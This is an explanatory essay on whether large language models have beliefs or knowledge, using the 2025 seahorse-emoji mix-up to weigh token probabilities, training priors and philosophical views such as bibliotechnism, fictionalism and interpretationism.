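# Beliefs and knowledge in large language models, and what agreement between models shows

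## What belief, knowledge and a training prior are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, after training on a very large body of human writing. People describe models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude in the terms they use for one another, saying that a model thinks or knows something, or was wrong about it. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. The disagreement has practical consequences. Smolin and Wilder (2026) observe in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that an evaluator who tests a model for deception assumes that the model has beliefs to misreport. A developer who asks several models the same question and accepts the majority answer assumes that agreement among models confirms the answer, an assumption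 Konigsberg rejects in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*.

In 2025, users asked chatbots whether there is a seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that lets phones and computers display the same characters, has none. duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Claude, models from different companies, both answered that there was one. Futurism quotes a reply in which Claude Sonnet 4 gave a unicorn, then a wave, then an apology, and still claimed that the seahorse emoji exists. Google's AI Mode answered correctly and attributed the idea to a collective false memory. Many people do "remember" the emoji, and Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* traces an actual seahorse character to a 1988 Toshiba word processor, so the claim is false only for Unicode. Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reports that five newer models, including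 GPT-5.4, all answered no. Models from different companies have therefore agreed on a false answer and later on the true one, so their agreement alone does not show whether an answer is true.

Two models might give the same answer because both know the fact. That could explain the recent "no" but not the "yes" of 2025, because nobody can know something false. Both might instead have absorbed the same claim from human writing, whether or not it was true. Theia Vogel, whose analysis of the case duncan.dev quotes, suggests that models may believe in the emoji "because so many humans in the training data do". The models might also share a habit of answering. Unicode has many sea creatures, and a model that has learned this pattern will tend to say yes to another, even if it never saw a sentence about a seahorse emoji. Vogel calls this a convergent belief, though a tendency to say yes need not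 be a belief. Finally, it may be that neither model believes anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that since developers train these systems from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they have concern statistical correlations between tokens. On that view, GPT-5's "yes" did not reflect a mistaken belief about emoji.

These explanations overlap. Most people who know which emoji exist learned it from what others wrote or showed them, so a claim picked up from text can still be knowledge.

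### How a language model produces an answer

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model produces text. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of computations called layers, and at each layer a token's list takes in information from the tokens before it. The model then outputs a probability distribution over next tokens, with a high probability for "Louisiana" and a low one for "banana". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. Because this drawing, called sampling, is random, the same model can answer yes to a question on one run and no on the next.

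The weights are the adjustable numbers that fix how the layers compute. In pretraining, developers show the model the start of a passage and adjust the weights slightly to give the token that came next a higher probability, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. In post-training, they fit the model to examples of helpful responses and then usually reward it for responses that people rate highly. Wagner and Abend (2025) stress how different the two aims are in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* Pretraining trains a model to match the spread of things people write, while a pure reward for good answers would push all the probability onto the single best-scoring response. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the model near its pretrained distribution.

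After training, each new conversation starts from the same weights. Conversations differ in their context, which consists of the instructions, the question, any documents a search tool has fetched, and the model's own output so far. An instance of the model is one running conversation or task with its own context. The information in an answer can therefore come from the weights or the context, which matters when models agree. In Opper's test, the model Sonar Pro, which searches the web, supported its "no" by quoting Emojipedia. That answer may have depended little on what the model learned in training.

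A model's internal activations are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers with access to the model can read and change them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to working out from a brain scan whether somebody believes the claim they are considering. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about that property, but researchers need further experiments to find out whether the model uses this information in choosing its output.

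### Belief, credence and knowledge

In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives nearly the same definition and adds that we can believe something without thinking about it, as adults believe they have heads but hardly ever reflect on it. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so a model that answered in both English and German that a seahorse emoji exists would be expressing one belief, if it had any beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a system to regard something as true. Some look at its behaviour and others at its internal representations.

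Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard way to measure a credence is by betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open, so their credence that it is open is 0.75. A person can have a high credence in a proposition without believing it. For example, someone with a ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the question as unsettled.

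In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who asks about a quantity may want a belief, a credence or only a best guess, which can be a very weak commitment. They also distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which report what the speaker thinks is most likely. A football referee who trusts a normally reliable linesman and passes on his mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. If GPT-5 and Claude had beliefs about emoji in 2025, their shared "yes" could also have been honest but not truthful.

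Knowledge requires more than belief. The traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier criticised that analysis in 1963, and most later accounts amend it but still hold that knowing something involves believing it. Friedl and colleagues note that no theory of knowledge is universally accepted. Even so, the "yes" is not knowledge, because it is false. The later "no" is true, but that alone does not make it knowledge, because a model that denied the existence of every emoji it was unsure about would be right about the seahorse by luck.

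### Why a token probability is not yet a credence

If a model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.7, that does not necessarily mean it has a credence of 0.7 that the emoji exists, for several reasons.

The probability belongs to a string of characters, and many strings can express one proposition. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that may name the French capital with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings with the same meaning. If $x$ is the question, $z$ a possible output and $B$ a function that sorts outputs by meaning, the probability of meaning $k$ is

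$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Researchers sample many of a model's answers to a question, use another model to reduce each to a short canonical form, and count how many have each meaning. The first model's confidence is the share of answers with the most common meaning.

Even a probability for a meaning can stand for different things. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, Wagner and Abend distinguish the chance that a text about the coin would report heads, which depends on writers' habits; the chance that the coin lands heads, which is 0.6; and the distribution that makes the best predictions, which puts all the probability on heads because always guessing heads is right most often. A model that estimates one of these perfectly can give a different number from a model that estimates another. Writers' habits can also be a bad guide to the facts. Wagner and Abend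 cite an earlier finding that language models overstate how often bananas are green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Asking the model to state a probability in words doesn't settle what the number stands for either. Konigsberg objects that a model may write that rain has a 70% chance because the sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned 0.7 to rain.

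The gap is sometimes narrow, though. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families on four sets of questions. They found that models fresh from pretraining were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answered directly, although nobody had trained them to be. For example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence were right. Reinforcement learning in post-training broke this calibration, and so did having the model reason step by step before answering. Chatbots typically go through such training and often reason this way. Calibration is also not enough for credence, since a printed table of how often it rains in each month is well calibrated but has no beliefs.

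An economist could measure a person's credence by offering bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a language model cannot receive the winnings and might not care about them if it could. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the credence as a hidden quantity that many different outputs reflect, each with some noise. On their account, no single output is the credence, but the probabilities that highly capable models state in words measure it fairly well.

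### Priors and training priors

In Bayesian statistics a prior is the probability a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Bayes's rule turns it into a posterior, the probability after the evidence:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)},$$

where $H$ is the hypothesis and $D$ the evidence. For coins there is a convenient way to express a prior, as a number of imaginary earlier flips. Ann starts as if she had seen one head and one tail, and Ben as if he had seen seven heads and three tails. Both now watch the coin land heads once and tails three times. Ann's estimate of the chance of heads becomes 2/6, or 0.33, and Ben's becomes 8/14, or 0.57. They saw the same flips and updated by the same rule, and they still disagree about which side is likelier.

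Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied this idea to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They used each of the model's answers to form the next question, a procedure designed to sample from its prior. They describe priors as a way to capture the knowledge a model implicitly uses. "Knowledge" is a loose term here, since a prior can be wrong, and a model can have one even where there is no fact to know.

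Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed this with coin flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave models 50 variants of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". The models, which included Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi, all favoured heads. Stating a different bias in the prompt barely changed the predictions of models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Including example flips worked much better. Three examples noticeably improved the predictions, but even a hundred did not make them fully match the coin's bias. Gupta and colleagues do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian, only that their predictions shift much as a Bayesian's would.

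The lean towards heads is a training prior, a tendency to give certain answers that a model has from training, before it reads anything relevant in its context. The models share this lean, so it is also a shared training prior. Knowledge can't explain it, because there was no actual flip for the models to know about.

Konigsberg warns that models trained on much the same text do not necessarily have the same prior. The training data helps to produce the prior, but the prior lies in the weights, and two models trained on identical text will have different weights if their designs, random starting points or post-training differ. He concludes that no two distinct models have a common prior. That is right if a common prior means the same probability for everything, as some theorems about agreement require. It is too strict for the seahorse case, where two models need only favour the same answer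 to the question at hand, as Gupta and colleagues' models did.

Models may also share a tendency because their training texts describe the same world. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), a study of similarities between the internal representations of different models, acknowledges that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo were trained on largely overlapping web text, code, books and Wikipedia. It leaves open how to separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared world. Two models may both name Paris as the capital of France because they were trained on the same encyclopedia, but the encyclopedia lists Paris because it is the capital.

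### What "shared" can mean

Saying that two models share something about the seahorse emoji may mean only that they have the same tendency to say yes, as the coin-flip models do. It may instead mean that both believe the emoji exists or, for a true proposition, that both know it. This is a shared epistemic state, and neither model needs any information about the other to be in it.

Common knowledge is much more demanding, because everyone must know the proposition, know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which each student knows the instructor will be late but thinks she may be the only one who knows. Once one student says so aloud, they all know that the others know. Two models that, in separate conversations, correctly deny that the emoji exists are at best in the students'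 position before anyone spoke.

Do language models believe or know anything, and which facts would settle it? When two models give the same answer, do they share knowledge, or only tendencies left by similar training? Answering the second question requires some view on belief. If models have no beliefs, GPT-5 and Claude could share at most a tendency. Their agreement might still carry information about the world, as the agreement of two thermometers does, but it would not be agreement in opinion. If models do have beliefs, a single matching answer is not enough to show a shared belief, and the further evidence needed depends on what belief is. An investigator who thinks of belief as a pattern in behaviour will want to know how both models answer and act across many related questions, while one who thinks of it as an inner representation will want to examine their activations.

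## The case that language models have no beliefs

Several philosophers think that language models have no beliefs. Some begin with what a language model computes, some with the nature of belief, and some with what it takes for words to mean anything, so a reply that defeats one argument may not defeat the others.

### Predicting words

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. She might then say that both of them knew. Shanahan accepts this as casual talk, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park, but he holds that only Bob really knew.

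Someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" into BOT is in effect asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. The same is true of "Twinkle twinkle" and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". A reader sees a historical fact, a nursery rhyme and an event in a novel, but the model inside BOT performs the same operation each time. Shanahan argues that a bare language model fundamentally only predicts sequences of words, so it does not know where Burundi is. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The nursery rhyme shows the difference, because a system may know that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" does not state a fact that anyone could know. Konigsberg similarly argues that models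 have output distributions and not beliefs.

Shanahan uses "the bare model" to mean the network and its weights, without the software that turns it into a chatbot. His claim about the whole chatbot, which he calls BOT, is weaker. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether BOT has beliefs, but that a simple question-answering system has none, because it cannot use the words "true" and "false" as people do. Bob, the person in his example, can check a claim by looking at a map or asking a neighbour. Shanahan allows that the word "belief" might suit some future system built around a language model, and he accepts that a model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

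The nursery rhyme shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but not that a system with one must lack the other. Bob presumably has both. The argument therefore depends on the claim that prediction is all the model does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. It treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does, and it ignores post-training. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object similarly that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but not *just* dyed linen and cotton. Both replies leave open whether models have beliefs, and show that answering the question requires examining the trained model.

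Shanahan grants that training might produce unexpected mechanisms, but says that none of them could be sensitive to truth, because the bare model has nothing outside text to check its words against. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. A woman who had spent her life locked in a library could never visit Burundi, but she could notice that some books contradict others and work out which were more reliable. Being unable to check claims against the world makes tracking the truth harder, but not impossible. Whether models do anything like this has to be tested by experiments on their activations.

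### A norm of truth

The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that language models have no beliefs because, given their structure, none of their states are subject to a norm of truth. Someone who believes there is a seahorse emoji has made a mistake if there isn't one, while someone who only imagines one has not. Many philosophers conclude from such cases that a norm of truth applies to belief and helps make it the attitude it is.

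People who deny that belief has a norm can ignore Hernandez Flowerman's argument. Among those who accept one, "mere constitutivists" accept it only in a trivial or conceptual sense. They think, roughly, that calling a state a belief already implies that it is incorrect if false. Normativists make a stronger claim, for instance that people really ought to believe only what is true. She concludes that models lack beliefs on both views. The constitutivist view is modest, and many people who have never thought about norms would probably accept it.

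The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, says that the norm for a model's outputs is plausibility rather than truth. Cappelen and Dever reply that training can give a model the aim of truth. A heart has the function of circulating blood because hearts that did so helped earlier animals survive. Training likewise keeps weights that score well and changes those that score badly. Most of the people who wrote the training text were trying to say true things, so, they argue, training produces a model that aims at truth.

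Pretraining is a difficulty for Cappelen and Dever's story because a model scores well by matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If a writer remembers a seahorse emoji, which never existed, a model that predicts the false memory scores better than one that predicts a correction. Pretraining therefore seems to select for matching text, with truth as a frequent by-product, much as a heart makes a thumping noise though thumping is not its function. Post-training fits their story better. When developers reward a model for reaching the known answer to a mathematical problem, correct answers score well because they are correct. Even then, a function of getting things right is not enough for belief. A thermometer has that function, and its misreadings are errors, but nobody thinks it believes anything about the weather. Cappelen and Dever's story can therefore at most remove an obstacle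 to belief.

### Words without intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that a string of words has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models cannot have those intentions. It concludes that their outputs have no literal meaning.

The case for the premise about intentions begins with an example. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see what it is and take her to mean the equipment, which would make her remark true. Yet most people judge that what she said was false, so the meaning of "bat" must have depended on what she intended. The point is supposed to hold for every word, because intentions also settle which variety of a language someone is speaking. "There is something in the boot" is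 about footwear in Toronto but may be about the luggage compartment of a car in London. Sita can have the relevant intention without consciously thinking about meanings, as long as her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the equipment, explains why she said "bat".

One reason offered for denying that a model could have something similar is that it receives the characters of "bat" as the same numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true only of the input. Each layer takes in context, so "bat" in a sentence about caves and "bat" in a sentence about cricket will normally have different numbers after a few layers. A more general reason, which this doesn't answer, is that any set of numbers can be interpreted in endlessly many ways, and the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans. But one could say the same of the firing patterns in Sita's brain. Something must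 make her brain states be about bats, and until the critic says what it is, nobody can tell whether a model lacks it.

Even if language models' outputs are meaningless, the models might still have beliefs, since a creature can have beliefs without meaningful words. A dog, for example, may believe that dinner is coming. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) also holds that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, but it separates meaningful speech from mental representation with the example of a parrot, whose brain may represent things even if its speech means nothing. So meaningless output would not prove that GPT-5 had no belief about the seahorse emoji. But its "yes" would no more be an assertion than marks left in the sand by a wandering ant, so we would lose the most obvious evidence that it had such a belief.

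### Make-believe

If chatbots produce meaningless strings, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Mallory proposes that users pretend a character has answered their question. The chatbot's text is a prop in this game, like the floor when children play that it is lava. The children do not believe the floor is lava, but the real floor determines where they may step. Mallory's account differs from role-play accounts of chatbots, in which the model plays a part.

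People can use pretence to learn facts. A listener who is told that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pictures Italy as a boot and finds out where Crotone is. Mallory compares a chatbot most closely to a pocket calculator, which has no grasp of numerals. The calculator's user treats the marks on the display as an answer, and gains knowledge because those marks reliably match the correct results. A particular chatbot can be used in this way only if it is reliable enough, which depends on how its developers built it.

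Mallory argues for this by elimination. Leading theories of meaning imply that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, yet people treat them as meaningful. Either there is mass delusion on a possibly unprecedented scale, or most people are playing along, which Mallory considers more likely. The argument depends on those theories being right. Someone who thinks they fit human speakers well but machines badly can reply that the outputs do mean something, so users are neither deluded nor pretending.

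### Borrowed meaning and new names

Bibliotechnism accepts that a language model's outputs can mean something but denies that the model has beliefs. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, technologies that pass on what people have written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops the comparison and names the view. A reader can learn from a biography that Shakespeare was born in 1564 even though the book has no beliefs, because its words get their meaning from an author who did. If a model's words get their meaning in the same way, we can explain why its output makes sense without supposing that it believes anything.

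One objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think a bibliotechnist can answer it. A simple program that swaps the names in sentences might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody ever thought of it, but it is meaningful because the program copied words that people had used meaningfully and reliably preserves the structure that holds them together. A program that picked words at random might produce the same sentence, but only by chance, as wind might blow sand into the shape of letters. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models resemble the name-swapper, because models trained on intelligible text reliably produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

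*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* disputes this with a thought experiment. Suppose people had written the same texts in English\*, a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. Training would have produced the same weights and outputs, so the paper concludes that the model is not really sensitive to intelligibility. But the texts and outputs would still be intelligible to people who speak English\*, with different meanings. A photocopier would also make identical copies in both worlds, and their meaning would depend on the language of the original, as it should if the meaning is borrowed.

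Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a harder problem, which they call novel reference. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name apparently refers to Robespierre. If no earlier text used that name for him, the name cannot have gotten its reference from earlier text.

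The problem is sharper when the thing named is new as well. Suppose a model draws a castle out of slashes and hyphens, in an arrangement that has never existed before. It calls the taller tower Brindle and writes "Brindle has three windows". A reader can count the windows and find that the sentence is true, so "Brindle" seems to refer to the tower. No human author had ever used the word for that tower, because the tower didn't exist until the model drew it. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If the theory is right and the name does refer, then the model had an intention, and bibliotechnism is false.

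A bibliotechnist could look for a person to supply the intention. Lederman and Mahowald consider the raters who give feedback in post-training, but they expect that models without such feedback could coin names just as well. The developers might supply it instead, just as a thermometer can meaningfully display a temperature nobody has ever thought about because its makers intended the numerals to be read in a certain way. But two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probabilities of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names. The user's intention doesn't seem necessary either, since a random process could generate the same prompt. The remaining candidate is the reader, but if being useful to a reader were enough, a frog that croaked only before rain, and whose croak sounded like "rain", would be speaking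 English.

Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who concedes that coined names are meaningless but holds that a model's other words have borrowed meaning. On this view, "Brindle has three windows" means nothing while "The taller tower has three windows" is true, although a reader checks both by counting the same windows. The bibliotechnist may be able to avoid this result. If the model wrote "I'll call the taller tower Brindle", every word except the name already had a borrowed meaning, and the name could get its reference from the description. This would amount to a new theory of how names enter a language, which Lederman and Mahowald say their opponents need to provide. The theory works less well for the name "Marion Starlight", because GPT-4 never stated whom it was naming. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that novel reference is some evidence for beliefs and intentions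 in models. This claim fits especially well with interpretationism, on which a system has whatever attitudes best explain its behaviour.

### Grounding, embodiment and justification

Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT has the full range of mental states, including beliefs. They start from the observation that hundreds of millions of people find that ChatGPT answers their questions, even though they know it is not alive. They argue that answering a question requires understanding it, and that understanding requires beliefs. When a sceptic objects that answering also requires something models lack, Cappelen and Dever conclude that models must have that thing too. They compare this reasoning to a murder inquiry. If Smith has signed a confession and the victim was shot, it is reasonable to infer that Smith owns a gun, even if most people in the area do not.

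Cappelen and Dever's argument from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions works only if that observation is beyond dispute, and it isn't. Sceptics agree that ChatGPT produces text that people use as an answer, but they deny that it answers in the sense that requires understanding. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whom Mallory quotes, describes calculators and thermometers as answering questions, and it would be a mistake to infer from this that they have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever know that many readers will find their strategy unsatisfying, so they also answer the main objections directly.

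Some argue that models lack grounding, a connection between their words and the things the words stand for. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to predict what two English speakers will say to each other. It has never seen the objects they discuss and could not pick them out, so it has learned only the form of the language. Cappelen and Dever reply that people constantly refer to things they could not pick out. Someone can write about the Tianzi mountains in China without having been there, and someone who is wrong about nearly everything Gödel did can still refer to him. On the theories they favour, a word refers to a thing through a causal chain running back to it, and the training text provides such a chain.

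That removes the need for direct perception, but not the need for intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* cites Saul Kripke, a founder of this tradition, who held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Models have the causal chain, but it is disputed whether they have the intention Kripke required.

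The embodiment objection comes partly from Shanahan, who holds that a system can have beliefs about the shared world only if it can update them on evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever reply that many dogmatic people still have beliefs. This doesn't answer Shanahan, because he requires only the ability to update, which a dogmatic person can have without using. As an example of a model updating, Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble. It gave a confidence of 99.9% that the marble was red, then lowered this to zero when they added that the marble was small. They also argue that being told something is a way of encountering a fact, so a system that receives only text still receives evidence.

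ChatGPT adjusted its answers correctly, but it could have done the same for a fictional bag of marbles. Shanahan's complaint was that a model treats the real Moon and the fictional Shire alike. Updating on evidence requires both working out what follows from a story and noticing when the story is false. The example shows that ChatGPT can do the first, but leaves open whether it can do the second.

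The last objection is that models have no justification for what they say and so cannot know it. What evidence does ChatGPT have, for example, when it says that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar? Cappelen and Dever deny that the training text told it, since at the start of training it did not understand English and could not be told anything. They suggest instead that a model believes something because it is inclined to say it, and that the inclination is itself evidence. A fluent speaker can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical because it feels wrong, and long exposure to the language makes that feeling trustworthy. A model's inclination to continue a sentence in a certain way may be trustworthy for a similar reason.

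Grammar is a favourable example, however, because speakers' habits determine which sentences are grammatical, so a feeling trained on those habits is unlikely to be far wrong. Unicode, not people's writing habits, determines which emoji exist. In 2025 GPT-5 was inclined to say that there was a seahorse emoji, although Unicode had none. On this proposal, that inclination would have been both its belief and its evidence for the belief. A model's inclination to say something could still be good evidence on subjects where people mostly write the truth, but someone would need to establish which subjects those are.

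### From predictors to agents

Much of this debate concerns chatbots that answer one question at a time. Developers now also run post-trained models as agents. They give a model tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, add the results of each tool's use to the model's context, and let it continue for many steps.

The category mistake Shanahan describes concerns only the bare model. He thinks post-training changes little, because a model trained on human feedback still predicts likely words, now weighted towards words that raters would approve of. That is a fair description of a model whose raters have made it more polite, but it is less helpful for a model that developers have rewarded for writing programs that pass tests, since its most likely output then depends on what works as well as on what people write. We can still call that output a likely continuation, but only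 in a sense that also applies to Bob's answer, "Burundi".

Shanahan's requirement about evidence applies to agents, and they come closer to meeting it than BOT did. Suppose an agent writes a program to sort a list, runs it, gets an unsorted list back and corrects the program. The unsorted list came from running the code and did not depend on what anyone said. Shanahan accepted in 2022 that talk of belief becomes more compelling for a whole system that consults outside sources, but he still urged caution because such a system does not share a human way of life.

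Proponents of the argument from intentions apply it to post-trained models too, because they regard fine-tuning as more training in predicting tokens. We can test the argument by looking at an agent's actions. Suppose a parent asks an agent to buy a bat for a child's cricket lessons. The agent writes "I will order a bat", opens a sports shop's website and looks for a child's size. If the same internal state led the agent both to write "bat" and to choose that shop, it has something very like Sita's unspoken intention. A critic may object that the agent's clicks are only more tokens, but the same reasoning would reduce Sita's speech to muscle movement.

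Agents also often coin names. A bibliotechnist can explain the names of variables in a program, because the designers of the programming language decided how such names work, but would find it harder to explain a label such as "the Tuesday bug" that an agent invents in its notes and uses forty steps later to decide which file to open. Fictionalism has a different problem, because it needs somebody to do the pretending, and nobody does when two agents exchange messages that no person reads. Mallory limits fictionalism to the chatbots that existed in 2023 and accepts that later systems might really use language.

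Hernandez Flowerman's argument depends less than the others on how a model produces each word. A normativist can admit that the agent fixed its program after the failed test and still ask whether it ought to have done so, as a person ought to give up a belief that turns out to be false. Correcting an error doesn't establish such an obligation, since a thermostat also corrects the temperature of a cold room without being obliged to.

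## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, which a person either has or doesn't, and an outside observer can only make a good guess. On the second, which he calls interpretationism, having a belief is like having style, which is a matter of dressing and behaving in certain ways. Dennett wanted to keep something from both views. He thought there was an objective fact about whether someone has a belief, but that we can detect it only by interpreting what they do.

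Interpretationists hold that a language model has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as a believer, whatever goes on inside it. Critics who deny that models have beliefs often look for something beyond the words a model produces, such as an intention to use "bat" for the animal. Interpretationists don't require separate evidence of that kind.

### The intentional stance

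Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), a paper about systems whose behaviour we can sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. For example, an engineer could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in the chips, and a programmer could predict it from the code. The program's opponent has no time for either method. She assumes that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, so she expects it to move the queen. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. Taking the design stance means predicting what a thing will do from what its makers designed it to do. According to *Dennett's Ark*, the London Review of Books' review of his work, we take the intentional stance all the time because no other stance would predict so well.

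Dennett writes that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). This is a stronger claim than the one many people would accept, that the strategy describes how we talk about chess programs.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman give a more exact version, which Smolin and Wilder take as the starting point for their experiment. On this version, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Without the word "rational", the definition would exclude almost nothing. Suppose a model says that the seahorse emoji exists and then bets heavily that it doesn't. Someone could still claim that the model believes in the emoji and wants to lose the bet. Wilder points out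 in a blog post that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires will fit any behaviour, so an interpreter needs a standard for what a rational agent in that position would believe. People fall short of any such standard, so an interpretationist can require only rough rationality of a model. The words "sufficiently well" also make it vague which systems count as having beliefs.

The definition covers beliefs and desires together because we can't predict behaviour from either alone. A man who opens an umbrella may believe that it is raining and want to stay dry, or believe that it is sunny and want some shade. We have to watch what else he does to find out which. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated in 2023 with agents built on GPT-3.5. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The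 agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. Someone who did not know about the party would see only unconnected conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent has beliefs and desires on an interpretationist view.

On this view, a model can have beliefs even if it works by predicting tokens. Lederman and Mahowald observe that beliefs and desires can help predict behaviour that also has another explanation. In the same way, a chess player can correctly predict a program's queen move even though the programmer could have worked it out from the code.

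### Whether a believer must be conscious

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of dispositions, which are facts about what someone would do in various circumstances, including ones that never arise. On Robert Stalnaker's version, believing that it is raining means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it were raining and your other beliefs were true. Dispositionalism is close to interpretationism, since an interpreter also attributes beliefs based on what a system does and would do, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the two views lead to much the same conclusion about language agents. The more important disagreement is over which dispositions matter, since Stalnaker counts only those for behaviour and reasoning, while others also count dispositions to have conscious experiences.

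Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a view of the latter kind. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone with this belief will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Schwitzgebel holds that having the belief is just having this pattern of dispositions, as being an extravert is just being disposed to act and feel as extraverts do. He calls the view superficialism because only facts on the surface settle whether someone believes something. Brain states and low-level cognitive architecture lie below the surface and matter only because they support the pattern.

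Part of his case rests on what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan is disposed to act, think and feel exactly as she does but has a very different architecture. If philosophers ruled that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would need a third word for what the two friends have in common. That third word would be the useful one, because someone choosing a birthday present for either friend needs to know what they would enjoy wearing, not what architecture they have.

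Schwitzgebel counts experience as part of the surface because we care about it as well as behaviour. For example, you may want to know what a friend silently thinks of your new boyfriend's dungarees, even if she will never say. He concludes that an entity with no experiences could at best be an in-between case, with only some of what makes a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact with us, we could know that its members had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that we would know only that the aliens had the behavioural part of belief. Both sides would then expect the same things of the aliens, and would disagree largely about which part of the pattern to call belief.

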